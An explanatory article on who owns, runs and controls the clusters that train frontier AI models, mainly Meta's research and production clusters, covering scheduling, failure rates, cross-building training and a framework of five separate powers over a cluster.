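# Who owns and controls the clusters that train frontier AI models

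## What a training cluster is, and what it means to control one

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train them on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Who has these clusters helps determine who can build such a model and who could halt the work. But having a cluster can mean owning the chips, keeping them running or using them to train a model, and a different firm may do each.

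An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. A neural network works by doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers, and an accelerator can do far more of these at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units), after their original purpose. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Compute means the AI computing capacity of chips that are installed, powered and ready to use. Chips can take weeks or months to become operational after delivery, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by a fast network so that one job can run across many of them.

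### Why one training run needs so many chips

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. People often confuse the two, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for both.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives training figures for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model's main training phase, and each of its Nvidia H100 chips delivered about 400 teraFLOP/s in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which together would need about 67 days if nothing broke.

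Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a general form of this sum when they estimate what a run costs:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training job achieves. For Llama 3 it was about 41% of a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. At that speed, training would take roughly 26 million chip-hours. Multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars.

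Training uses many chips partly to save time and partly because the model does not fit on one. An H100 in Meta's cluster has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs more memory for working data. Meta therefore split each copy of the model across 128 chips in sixteen servers. Each server held a different group of layers, and its eight chips split the calculations for each layer. Meta ran 128 copies side by side, each on a different portion of the text, using all 16,384 chips. After every step, the copies combined the corrections they had computed, so that all of them started the next step from the same updated model.

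That pooling makes the network important. No copy can continue until the slowest has sent its results, and as Meta (2024) explained in a June engineering post, a slow exchange among a few chips can hold up the whole job. A breakdown is worse, because one failed GPU may force the whole job to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Over 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or between eight and nine a day, of which 47 were planned. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, thanks to quick restarts and extensive automation.

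So a count of chips is a poor guide to what they can do together. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. It rented the facility out instead.

A training cluster can span several buildings, though distance makes this harder. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 inside one building, but by Llama 4 was running jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs across several. The engineers kept the parts of the job that communicate most close together. Over the long links they sent only the data pooled between copies of the model, because that step can overlap with other work and so tolerates delay. About 11% of the traffic crossed between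 buildings. The paper predicts that training will spread further, because no single site can draw enough power for the next generation of runs. Nothing in the engineering requires one party to own the whole cluster.

### Counting unlike chips

Most large fleets mix several generations and makes of accelerator, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the fleet's peak computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. (8-bit numbers are short and imprecise, and therefore fast to work with.) The H100 figure is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count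 as 2.3 million H100e.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic is a convention. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI used 16-bit speeds, and the relative speed of two chips can change with precision, so H100e figures from different years or authors may not be comparable. The unit also leaves out memory and networking. The total is the same whether a hundred thousand H100e are in one cluster or spread over forty unconnected sites, but only the cluster could handle a training run that needs them all at once.

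Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. The 16,384 chips used to train the largest Llama 3 model would be less than a thousandth of that.

### What the chips are for

A developer can use the same accelerators for training, research experiments or inference. A large training run occupies thousands of them for weeks, all working in sync. Research experiments vary widely in size. A researcher may test an idea on a single chip, or train a series of small models to predict how a big one will behave. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. Each request is largely independent of the others, so a company can place copies of the model at many sites, and it mainly needs enough copies to be free when requests arrive.

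Final training runs for released models appear to take up a small share of what developers spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. These estimates measure spending, have wide error bars, and exclude inference for customers. Even so, they suggest that much of the competition for chips inside a company is between researchers' experiments.

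Companies have built different kinds of cluster for these uses. A company runs a research cluster mainly for its researchers, who submit many varied and changing jobs. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, which describes Meta's research clusters, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) write that such clusters are "by definition, expected to have constantly changing workloads". The best known of Meta's research clusters is the AI Research SuperCluster. A production cluster is part of the infrastructure that also serves the company's products, and shares its scheduling, storage and reliability practices.

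In software engineering, "production" means a company's live systems, and a production cluster is one that belongs to them. It can train models as well as serve them to customers, although the name leads many readers to assume that training happens elsewhere. Meta trained Llama 3 on production clusters, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses the word in the same way. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs "in our production for LLM training" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot). Production clusters can also be used for research. When Meta (2024) presented two new clusters of 24,576 GPUs in March of that year, it said that they supported AI research as well as Llama 3.

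### Five powers over a cluster

"Control" of a cluster bundles together at least five powers, and it helps to pull them apart.

Title is legal ownership, the right to sell the chips, lease them out or pledge them to a lender. Operation is running the machines, which includes holding the administrator accounts, replacing dead parts and keeping the network up. Allocation is deciding whose job runs and when. On a shared cluster, this usually means setting priorities and quotas (the amount of compute within which a team's jobs are guaranteed to start). Use is submitting the job and choosing what to train. Denial is the ability to switch the machines off or shut a user out, which is possible because chips are physical things in a known place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on compute as a policy lever, points out that restricting access to data, algorithms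 or finished models is much harder.

One company often holds all five powers. A hypothetical case in which a different party holds each one shows how much control each gives on its own. In this case, an AI lab is ten days into a seventy-day training run on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators.

| Power | Who holds it | How that party could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Title | An investment fund, which bought the chips and leases them out | End the lease as its terms allow, and reclaim the chips |
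| Operation | A data-centre company, which runs the servers for a fee | Shut down the servers or disconnect the network |
| Allocation | A technology group, which rents the whole cluster and shares out time among its own teams and outside labs | Cut the lab's quota, or give another job priority |
| Use | The lab | Cancel its own job |
| Denial | The landlord, which controls the building's power supply and has kept a contractual right to cut it | Cut the power |

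The fund is the owner, but it may have the least control of the five over the next few weeks. It has no password and no key to the building. If its lease requires ninety days' notice, the lab will finish training a month before the notice period ends.

The technology group can act within minutes and does the least damage. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's scheduling software routinely stops less important jobs when an urgent one needs their machines, saving a checkpoint of each job first. This is called preemption. A lab whose job is stopped this way loses time but keeps its work. If the landlord cuts the power without warning, the lab loses everything since the last checkpoint, and it can't reach the checkpoints themselves unless it has kept copies elsewhere.

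The data-centre company could end a training run just by no longer making repairs. At the rate of breakdowns Meta saw on a cluster of this size, the run would before long have too few working machines to continue. The example is also a little artificial, since whoever runs the servers can always turn them off, though in this case the company has no right to. Anyone assessing a real cluster has to ask separately what the contracts permit and what a person in the machine room could do anyway.

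Each of the five parties can stop the run, but only the lab decides what the model learns, and the lab could not have started the run without the other four. Those four have less power once the run is over. If the lab has copied the finished model to another site, it keeps the model even if they cut off this cluster.

Real arrangements also divide these powers, though less neatly. In May 2026, after SpaceX rented Colossus to Anthropic, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end on 90 days' notice, and added that "we might need it back at some point", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The terms have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Anthropic's October filing for a stock-market listing that neither side can give notice before January 2027. SpaceX therefore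 has the power to end Anthropic's access, but can't use it until next year.

Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines for their own customers. The developers may earn money from this, but Epoch AI notes that they may lack operational control over those machines and so be unable to switch them to research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes that many clusters are available remotely, so a cluster's location does not establish who controls it either.

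Published figures rarely make clear which of the five powers a company holds over the chips it is said to have. Meta announced in March 2024 that its infrastructure would include 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, but it didn't separate the chips it would own from those it might rent. Epoch AI keeps one count by owner, which credits rented chips to the cloud company, and another by user, which credits them to the developer. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon is therefore part of Amazon's total in the first count and Anthropic's in the second. Both counts are reasonable, but Epoch AI says the ownership figures show which companies "control the world's AI compute", and the imaginary fund mostly lacked control even though it had clean legal title.

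## Meta's research clusters and how they were run

Meta has described its research clusters in unusual detail, first when it announced them and later in a study of how they ran. They date from the early 2020s and use Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Meta built its next clusters differently, but these still show how a company shares one big machine among many researchers.

### The AI Research SuperCluster

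*Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (Meta, January 2022) presented RSC, a cluster on which researchers would train large models for language, vision and speech, eventually with trillions of parameters. Meta wanted the models to detect harmful content on its platforms, provide live translation, and support the metaverse, a virtual world that it expected to become the next major computing platform.

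RSC started with 6,080 A100s in 760 servers. Meta planned to complete it, with 16,000 A100s, by mid-2022 but did not announce the full cluster until May 2023 (Meta, 2023). The finished cluster had a peak speed of almost 5 exaFLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. About 5,000 H100s would match that speed, and Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on more than three times that many.

Meta's previous research system, designed in 2017, had 22,000 of Nvidia's older V100s, more chips than RSC ever had, and ran 35,000 jobs a day. But in early tests, even at its initial size, RSC trained large language models three times as fast as Meta's older infrastructure, so a model with tens of billions of parameters would take three weeks to train instead of nine.

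Outside firms helped build Meta's research supercomputer. Penguin Computing, which Meta called its "architecture and managed services partner", helped install the hardware and set up major parts of the cluster's management software. Saladi and Bray (2023), in *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research and Supporting Large-Scale Model Training*, credit a small team of Meta engineers, spread over several locations, with designing, building and operating it. So Meta operated the machine with some hired help and decided which of its researchers' jobs would run.

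### Why Meta cut it off from the internet

Meta had trained models on the 2017 system using only open-source and other public data. For RSC, it also wanted to use material that people had posted on its products. A model needs many real examples of harmful posts to learn to recognise them. But using this material would put user data on a machine built for open-ended experiments.

Meta isolated RSC from the internet, with no direct connection in either direction, and traffic could reach the cluster only from Meta's production data centres. Before any data entered, a privacy review had to confirm that Meta had anonymised it or otherwise protected it. The data stayed encrypted from storage to the GPUs, and the system decrypted it only in memory, just before training. Meta regularly deleted the data and the encryption keys.

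Four days after the announcement, Meta amended the text to note that some audio, images and video can't be fully anonymised for research, and that other safeguards must protect them. Speech and vision were two of RSC's main purposes, so this exception may have covered much of its data. Most of the public evidence on how well these safeguards worked comes from Meta itself.

Isolation also mattered for competition. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, pointed out that the link to Facebook and Instagram would let Meta build models on data that other research teams could not easily get.

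### What ran on the clusters

By 2024 Meta had two such clusters. Kokolis and colleagues at its AI research lab studied both. RSC-1 had 16,000 A100s and ran all kinds of machine-learning work, including language models. RSC-2 had 8,000 and concentrated on computer vision. The study covers 11 months of records, 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours. Researchers submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to RSC-1 and 4,400 to RSC-2.

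Average utilisation, meaning the share of the cluster occupied by jobs, was 83% on RSC-1 and 85% on RSC-2. It does not measure how fast those jobs used the chips, so it differs from utilisation in cost estimates for training runs.

Most jobs were small, but a few large ones used most of the GPU time. On RSC-1, more than 40% of jobs used a single chip, to develop code or evaluate a model. Across the clusters, over 90% of jobs needed less than one eight-chip server, but these used under 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 chips or more took 66% of the GPU time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. The largest jobs, at around 4,000 chips, made up less than 1% of jobs and used 12% of the GPU resources.

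### A job, from submission to restart

Suppose a team wants to train a model on 1,024 of RSC-1's chips for ten days. A researcher submits a short script that states how many chips the job needs to Slurm, a scheduling program from scientific supercomputing. The job needs 128 servers to be free at once, because its parts run in sync. Slurm also tries to choose servers that are close together on the network.

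The first limit was a quota on the number of GPUs each group of users could hold, which depended on its project's allocation. A job within the quota might still have to wait because the clusters were full.

Slurm then ranks the waiting jobs by priority. Meta's ranking took account of the project's allocation and how long the job had waited, among other things, but Kokolis and colleagues don't give the exact formula. In general, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of Slurm's documentation, the program scores each job between 0 and 1 on several factors, multiplies each score by a weight that the administrators choose, and adds up the results. The factors include waiting time, which by default reaches its maximum after seven days; fair share, which is higher for teams that have used less than their allotted portion of the cluster; and the size of the job.

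SchedMD's example policy gives fair share 70% of the weight, and waiting time and size 15% each. Under it, a small new job from a team that has used little (fair share 0.9, the rest close to zero) scores 63 out of 100. A job that needs half the cluster, from a team that has used a lot (fair share 0.5) and has waited a full week, scores 35 + 15 + 7.5 = 57.5, so it ranks lower. If the administrators cut the weight of fair share to 45% and raise that of size to 40%, the big job still scores 57.5 but the small one drops to 40.5. The people who set these weights therefore have much of the control over who gets computing time, even though they never choose individual jobs.

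Slurm may preempt the team's job only after it has run for two hours. Meta chose this minimum so that even the lowest-priority jobs would make some progress. In practice, large jobs tended to have high priority and small ones low, so a large job often got its chips by displacing many small ones. About 10% of jobs on RSC-1 ended in preemption. Meta had already reported in 2023 that it had moved to a "dynamic QoS model" (quality of service, meaning priority classes for jobs) to reduce competition for chips.

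No job could last more than seven days, so the team's ten-day run has to be at least two jobs, with the second resuming from the first's last checkpoint.

While the job runs, the system checks every server every five minutes for faults such as an unreachable GPU, memory errors or a dead network link. After a serious fault, Slurm immediately takes the server out of service and reschedules every job that was on it. After a minor fault, it waits until the job finishes before removing the server. The engineers aimed for "no second job failure from a bad node" (server). Slurm automatically requeues a job that has lost a server, under the same job number. Researchers are responsible for writing code that saves checkpoints and can resume from them.

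When a large job fails and automatically returns to the queue, it keeps its high priority and may preempt hundreds of smaller jobs when it restarts. In one case, a 1,024-chip job failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such preemptions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on RSC-1.

### Mean time to failure

On RSC-1, hardware faults ended only about 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the runtime. This is because large jobs are much more likely to have a fault.

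The standard measure is mean time to failure (MTTF), the total running time divided by the number of failures. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day, so a single server would run for about 154 days on average before failing. A job across many servers stops when any one of them does, so the failure rates add up:

MTTF = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)

Doubling the number of servers halves the time between failures. *MCCL* (2026) gives an example that counts only network link failures. If each link lasted five years on average, the first job failure on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still come in under half an hour.

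| Chips in the job | Servers | Expected failures per day | MTTF at RSC-1's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.8 | 29 hours |
| 4,096 | 512 | 3.3 | 7.2 hours |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 13 | 1.8 hours |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 106 | 0.23 hours (14 minutes) |

Kokolis and colleagues published the projections in the last two rows, and the first two rows apply the same formula to smaller jobs. The researchers report that the formula matched their records for jobs of 4 to 512 servers, and later work such as *SPARe* (2026) relies on that finding. But the published numbers aren't all consistent. The paper gives an observed MTTF of 7.9 hours for 1,024-chip jobs, far below the 29 hours in the table, but around 10 hours for jobs four times the size.

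Above 4,096 chips, the figures are extrapolations from one cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours, compared with the projected 1.8 hours. This is only a partial check, because that run used newer chips on a different kind of cluster. Even Meta's two research clusters had very different failure rates. RSC-2 had only 2.34 failures per thousand servers per day, possibly because its jobs put less strain on the GPUs.

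The failure rate on RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the period, as engineers fixed one problem and another appeared. The main cause of trouble was a driver bug in late 2023 and a few servers with bad network links in the summer of 2024. Some of the increases came from new health checks, which revealed faults that had probably been there all along.

A few servers caused a disproportionate share of the failures. The engineers called servers that kept causing failures but passed routine checks "lemon nodes". They found 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2 by looking at each server's history. The 24 made up 1.2% of RSC-1's servers but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Detecting and removing lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%.

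### Effective training time

Frequent failures are tolerable if each one wastes little time. The effective training time ratio (ETTR) measures this as the share of available time, including time in the queue, in which a run makes progress. The rest of the time goes to waiting in the queue, saving checkpoints, restarting after a failure, and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

A 4,096-chip job with top priority spends negligible time queueing and fails about every 433 minutes. If it saves a checkpoint after every 60 minutes of training, and each save and each restart takes five minutes, then a failure loses 35 minutes on average. Thirty of those are repeated work, because the average failure comes halfway between checkpoints, and five are the restart. That leaves 398 minutes for training and saving. Saving takes five of every 65 minutes, so about 367 minutes are productive,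 and the ETTR is 367 ÷ 433, or 0.85.

Kokolis and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to estimate an average of around 0.9 for actual runs of 2,048 to 4,096 chips on RSC-1. They had no reliable way to track checkpoint and restart times across the cluster, so they too assumed five minutes for each.

By the same calculation, a job on 12,000 chips, the most the researchers thought one project could feasibly use, would fail about every 148 minutes and have a lower ETTR of roughly 0.70. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure but takes more time. A standard rule puts the best interval between saves at the square root of (2 × time per save × MTTF), here about 38 minutes, which raises the ETTR only to about 0.74. The researchers calculate that to reach 0.9, Meta would have to cut either the failure rate from 6.5 to about 1 or the time per save from five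 minutes to around ten seconds.

### Where the design strained

The RSC clusters suited a lab that ran hundreds of small experiments alongside a few large ones. Meta built them from mature parts and gave researchers plain servers and familiar tools. The chips were rarely idle. The two-hour minimum protected small jobs, while the priority system let important large jobs start quickly.

A single enormous run fits this arrangement badly. Larger jobs fail more often, and each failure wastes more chip time, so the loss grows with the square of the job's size. Each restart also disturbs other users, and a 12,000-chip job would leave them with only a quarter of RSC-1. Yet Meta increasingly needed to run such jobs, and in June 2024 it described a shift from training many models on relatively few GPUs each to "fewer jobs, but incredibly large ones".

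Meta's Research SuperCluster (RSC) used InfiniBand, a specialised network common in supercomputers. Meta (2025) reports that it then grew its clusters from 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 in less than two years, using a version of the more widespread Ethernet. Meta also changed how it built them. At an industry summit in 2025, a Meta vice-president contrasted the handcrafted supercomputers of research laboratories with his company's "mass-produced product", according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025).

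At the largest scale, Meta's engineers have also stopped letting one failure halt the whole job. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs, almost exactly the interval implied by RSC-1's failure rate, assuming eight chips per server. A full restart took up to 10 of those minutes, leaving as few as 8, or 44%, for training. Their method divides the job into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops for repairs. The others keep training, and the repaired group copies the model's current state from one of them before rejoining. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this raised effective training time to 80%.

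## How frontier training moved to production clusters

Meta trained the early versions of Llama, its family of language models, mostly on the RSC research cluster. It trained Llama 3 on production clusters. To make room for later models, it emptied or converted data centres that had been running its apps. Its largest training runs now depend on the same scheduling and storage software that the rest of the company uses.

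### Where Meta trained Llama 1, 2 and 3

Meta's papers differ on where Meta trained Llama 2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on RSC, then moved to production clusters for Llama 3, in a setup that "optimizes for production-grade reliability". But *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta pretrained the models on RSC "as well as internal production clusters". (Pretraining is the long main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The model card, a summary sheet at the end of the paper, also lists both.

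Power limits listed in the Llama 2 paper may explain the conflict. Each chip could draw up to 400 watts on RSC but only 350 on the production cluster. The paper's energy table lists 400 watts for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and 350 for the one with 34 billion. The 350 is unlikely to be a misprint, because the carbon emissions in the same table follow from these numbers. Meta therefore seems to have trained the 34-billion-parameter model on the production cluster and the other three on RSC. The 34-billion-parameter model took 31% of the 3.3 million GPU-hours, but Meta held it back because it had not had time to test its safety properly. If Meta did divide the training this way, the Llama 3 paper is correct about all the Llama 2 models that Meta released at the time. However, the Llama 2 paper doesn't specify which model ran where, and a single run could have used both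 clusters at different times.

Other accounts fit either version. Kokolis and colleagues write that the larger research cluster trained "some of the prominent LLMs", but don't name them. Meta (2024) credits RSC with "an important role" in Llama and Llama 2. Meta did some of Llama 2's fine-tuning and evaluation on other companies' clouds, so more than one company owned the machines that produced the finished models.

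Using two clusters also let Meta compare their networks. Both clusters had A100 chips, and the engineers found that the production cluster's cheaper network performed almost as well as RSC's for jobs of up to 2,000 chips.

### Why Meta did not just extend RSC

RSC was too small for Llama 3. The largest Llama 2 model took 1.72 million GPU-hours, or four and a half days on all 16,000 of RSC's chips. The largest Llama 3 model needed almost 50 times as much computation. At the same efficiency, it would have occupied all of RSC for about 220 days, even if nothing had broken.

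Meta therefore needed a bigger cluster and could start from either of two existing designs. Its research clusters used InfiniBand, and its production clusters used a version of Ethernet called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). Both networks let a chip in one server read and write memory in another without involving either server's main processor.

In June 2024, Meta explained that neither its RoCE nor its InfiniBand cluster design was ready. It had been building RoCE clusters for four years, but the largest had only 4,000 GPUs. Its InfiniBand research clusters had reached 16,000 GPUs, but they were not "tightly integrated into Meta's production environment", and Meta had not designed them for the newest chips and networks.

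The Llama 3 paper describes some of what integration involved. Researchers on RSC submitted jobs to a Slurm scheduler that managed only that cluster, while Llama 3's jobs went through MAST, the scheduler Meta uses across its regions. The data and checkpoints were on Tectonic, Meta's general-purpose file system, and the servers were Grand Teton machines, a design Meta uses across its data centres. Automated maintenance could update firmware and operating systems during the run. Meta already had people and tools to maintain these systems, but a separate research cluster could benefit from only part of their work.

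Meta (2025) recalls that when its AI clusters had 4,000 GPUs, a typical training job used 128 of them to train models that rank posts and recommend videos. Once the company began training large language models, it had to increase the size of a job to 2,000 GPUs and then 4,000 within a few weeks. The production clusters had the practices Meta wanted, but Meta had built them for much smaller jobs.

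### Two clusters of 24,576 chips

In late 2023 Meta assembled two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one networked with RoCE and the other with InfiniBand. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on the RoCE cluster and smaller ones on the InfiniBand cluster.

Meta sized each cluster to use all the power available in one data centre building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. At 700 watts each, 24,576 H100s draw about 17 megawatts, not counting the other hardware in the servers. Meta had no time to change the cooling, so it kept these chips air-cooled. It also moved supporting machines out of the hall to fit in more racks of GPUs.

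In the RoCE cluster, each rack held two servers with eight GPUs each. Each pod had 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, and the cluster had eight pods. Within a pod, all the GPUs could communicate at full speed at the same time. Between pods, the network had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. The largest Llama 3 job used up to 16,384 GPUs, more than five pods' worth, so the engineers had to arrange the work to keep most of the traffic inside pods. The InfiniBand cluster did not have this bottleneck. The engineers had designed the RoCE cluster to be quick to build.

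Neither large cluster worked well at first. In tests of how fast many chips could exchange data, Meta's small clusters reached over 90% of the expected speed from the start, while an unoptimised large cluster ranged from 10% to 90%. Meta changed its scheduler to account for which machines were close together on the network, and improved how the network routed traffic. These changes brought the large clusters up to 90% as well. By June, Meta was reporting that both networks performed equally well on large language models.

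Meta could therefore train a frontier model without InfiniBand, which it bought from Nvidia, also its chip supplier. The Llama 3 paper describes the RoCE network in more detail because Meta "fully own[s] its design". Meta used switches from Arista and switches built to designs it had shared through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware.

Storage made a difference too. Each chip's part of a checkpoint was at most 4 gigabytes, so 16,384 chips would save up to 65 terabytes. Saving that much would take about nine seconds at the storage system's peak speed of 7 terabytes a second, or about 33 seconds at the 2 terabytes a second it could sustain. For RSC, the researchers had assumed five minutes per save.

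### Five emptied data centres

Meta's researchers wanted another tenfold increase. The company usually builds data centres in groups of five or more identical buildings. In 2023, the power available to one building had limited the size of a cluster. To exceed that limit quickly, Meta emptied five adjacent production data centres and filled them with 129,000 H100s, "all in a matter of months", according to the company. That is about 25,800 chips per building, close to the size of each earlier cluster.

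Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president of engineering, said that the data centres were "serving live workloads" and that Meta had to take them down fast without an outage users would notice (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). He called this extremely expensive, because an emptied data centre does no useful work. Converge Digest reports that Meta also dug new trenches for fibre-optic cable, quadrupled network capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

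Meta's existing production sites gave it electrical power as well as good engineering practices. A company starting from nothing would have had to find land, a grid connection and cooling for around 90 megawatts of chips. Meta could reuse its buildings, but only because its other data centres had room for the web services it moved out. Training was harder on the power supply than those services had been. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of chips would sometimes pause or start together, making the site's power use fall or jump instantly by tens of megawatts.

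Meta probably trained Llama 4 on this cluster. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was training the model on more than 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*, and the job spanned several buildings.

### How one job spans several buildings

Li and colleagues explain how Meta divided the Llama 4 training job. Each building contained several "AI zones", and each link between buildings had an eighth to a third of the capacity needed for every chip to use it at full speed at once. Distance also added delay, with 99% of messages between buildings arriving within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

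The engineers matched each way of dividing the work to a level of the network:

| Level | What Meta divided there | Why it suits that level |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a zone | Individual calculations, long passages of text, and the specialised sub-networks known as experts | The chips exchange data constantly and need the fastest links |
| Between zones in a building | Groups of layers | Each group passes its results to the next, which may have to wait for them |
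| Between buildings | Copies of the model working on different data | Chips can send most of the data while they continue calculating |

The last row works because training computes its corrections one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the first. Once the chips finish one layer's corrections, they can start sending them to the other buildings while they compute the next layer's. All but a small part of the exchange therefore happens during computation.

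To save memory, Meta spread the parameters across these copies, so each building stored only part of the model and fetched the rest over the long links shortly before it was needed. Anyone who could cut the power to one building could therefore stop the whole job. Li and colleagues also consider a version that keeps a complete copy within each building and sends only the corrections between buildings. This needs more memory, but it reduces traffic on the long links and could let the other buildings continue if one failed.

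Researchers at Microsoft and several universities have recommended the opposite arrangement for distant sites, with different groups of layers in different buildings. Li and colleagues found that this was worse for dense models, which use every parameter to process every word, but better for models with many experts, because each additional expert adds to the data that the copies have to pool. In their tests and simulations, choosing the best arrangement made training up to 65% faster than it was with Meta's production settings. The choice will matter more as distances grow, and Meta expects to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where delays could reach several milliseconds.

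### Prometheus

After the 129,000-chip cluster, Meta began building Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's account from October, says that two years ago the site was an ordinary data centre running web traffic. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train Muse, the model family that followed Llama. The site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta plans to have about one million there.

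Meta built its Prometheus cluster in whatever space it could get: conventional data centre buildings, newer buildings designed for AI, weatherproof tents and rented space in other companies' data centres nearby, known as colocation. The chips come from two generations of Nvidia hardware, with a third due soon. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes backend aggregation, an extra network layer that links the buildings' separate networks and can also connect regions.

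Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on 2 October, estimates the site's size at 536,000 H100-equivalents and 471 megawatts, and lists Meta as both owner and user of the chips. Meta has said that a unit of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the first type it installed there, draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 471 megawatts would run roughly 240,000 chips, which is consistent with Meta's "hundreds of thousands".

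The planned million chips are harder to reconcile with the one gigawatt that Meta has announced for Prometheus. At 1.9 kilowatts each, they would need about 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to reach about one gigawatt in the third quarter of 2028, with 1.16 million H100-equivalents. That would be far fewer than a million chips, since each of the newer ones counts as more than two H100s. Meta may intend to go well beyond one gigawatt, or may be counting GPUs differently.

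Some of the site was still waiting for power this summer. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* used infrared drone video from 31 August to work out which tents were running. Four of the six tents in one group had warm roof vents, and a power plant at the site appeared to be running at about 69% of its capacity, which is consistent with four of six tents running. Further north, twelve more tents looked finished, but Meta had yet to connect them to their power plants, so any hardware inside was not yet usable.

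Meta's next large cluster, Hyperion, should start operating in 2028 and could eventually reach five gigawatts.

### What "production-grade reliability" amounted to

Lee and colleagues report an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while Muse Wonder was training on Prometheus. At that rate, a group of 8,000 GPUs, which runs for 192,000 GPU-hours a day, would be interrupted about four times a day. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or about 3.6 interruptions a day for a group of that size.

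By the same calculation, Llama 3's 16,384 chips would run for 21.2 million GPU-hours over 54 days. The run had 466 interruptions, an average of one every 45,600 GPU-hours, which is almost the same as on Prometheus. The table also includes the research clusters. Their failure rates were published per thousand servers, and each server has eight chips, so the rates already apply to 8,000 chips.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | GPU-hours between events | Events per day per 8,000 chips |
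|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | Hardware failures | 29,500 | 6.5 |
| RSC-2 | Hardware failures | 82,000 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 run | Unplanned interruptions from hardware | 65,000 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 run | All unplanned interruptions | 50,700 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 run | All interruptions | 45,600 | 4.2 |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | Interruptions | 47,000 | 4.1 |
| Prometheus, later | Interruptions | 54,000 | 3.6 |

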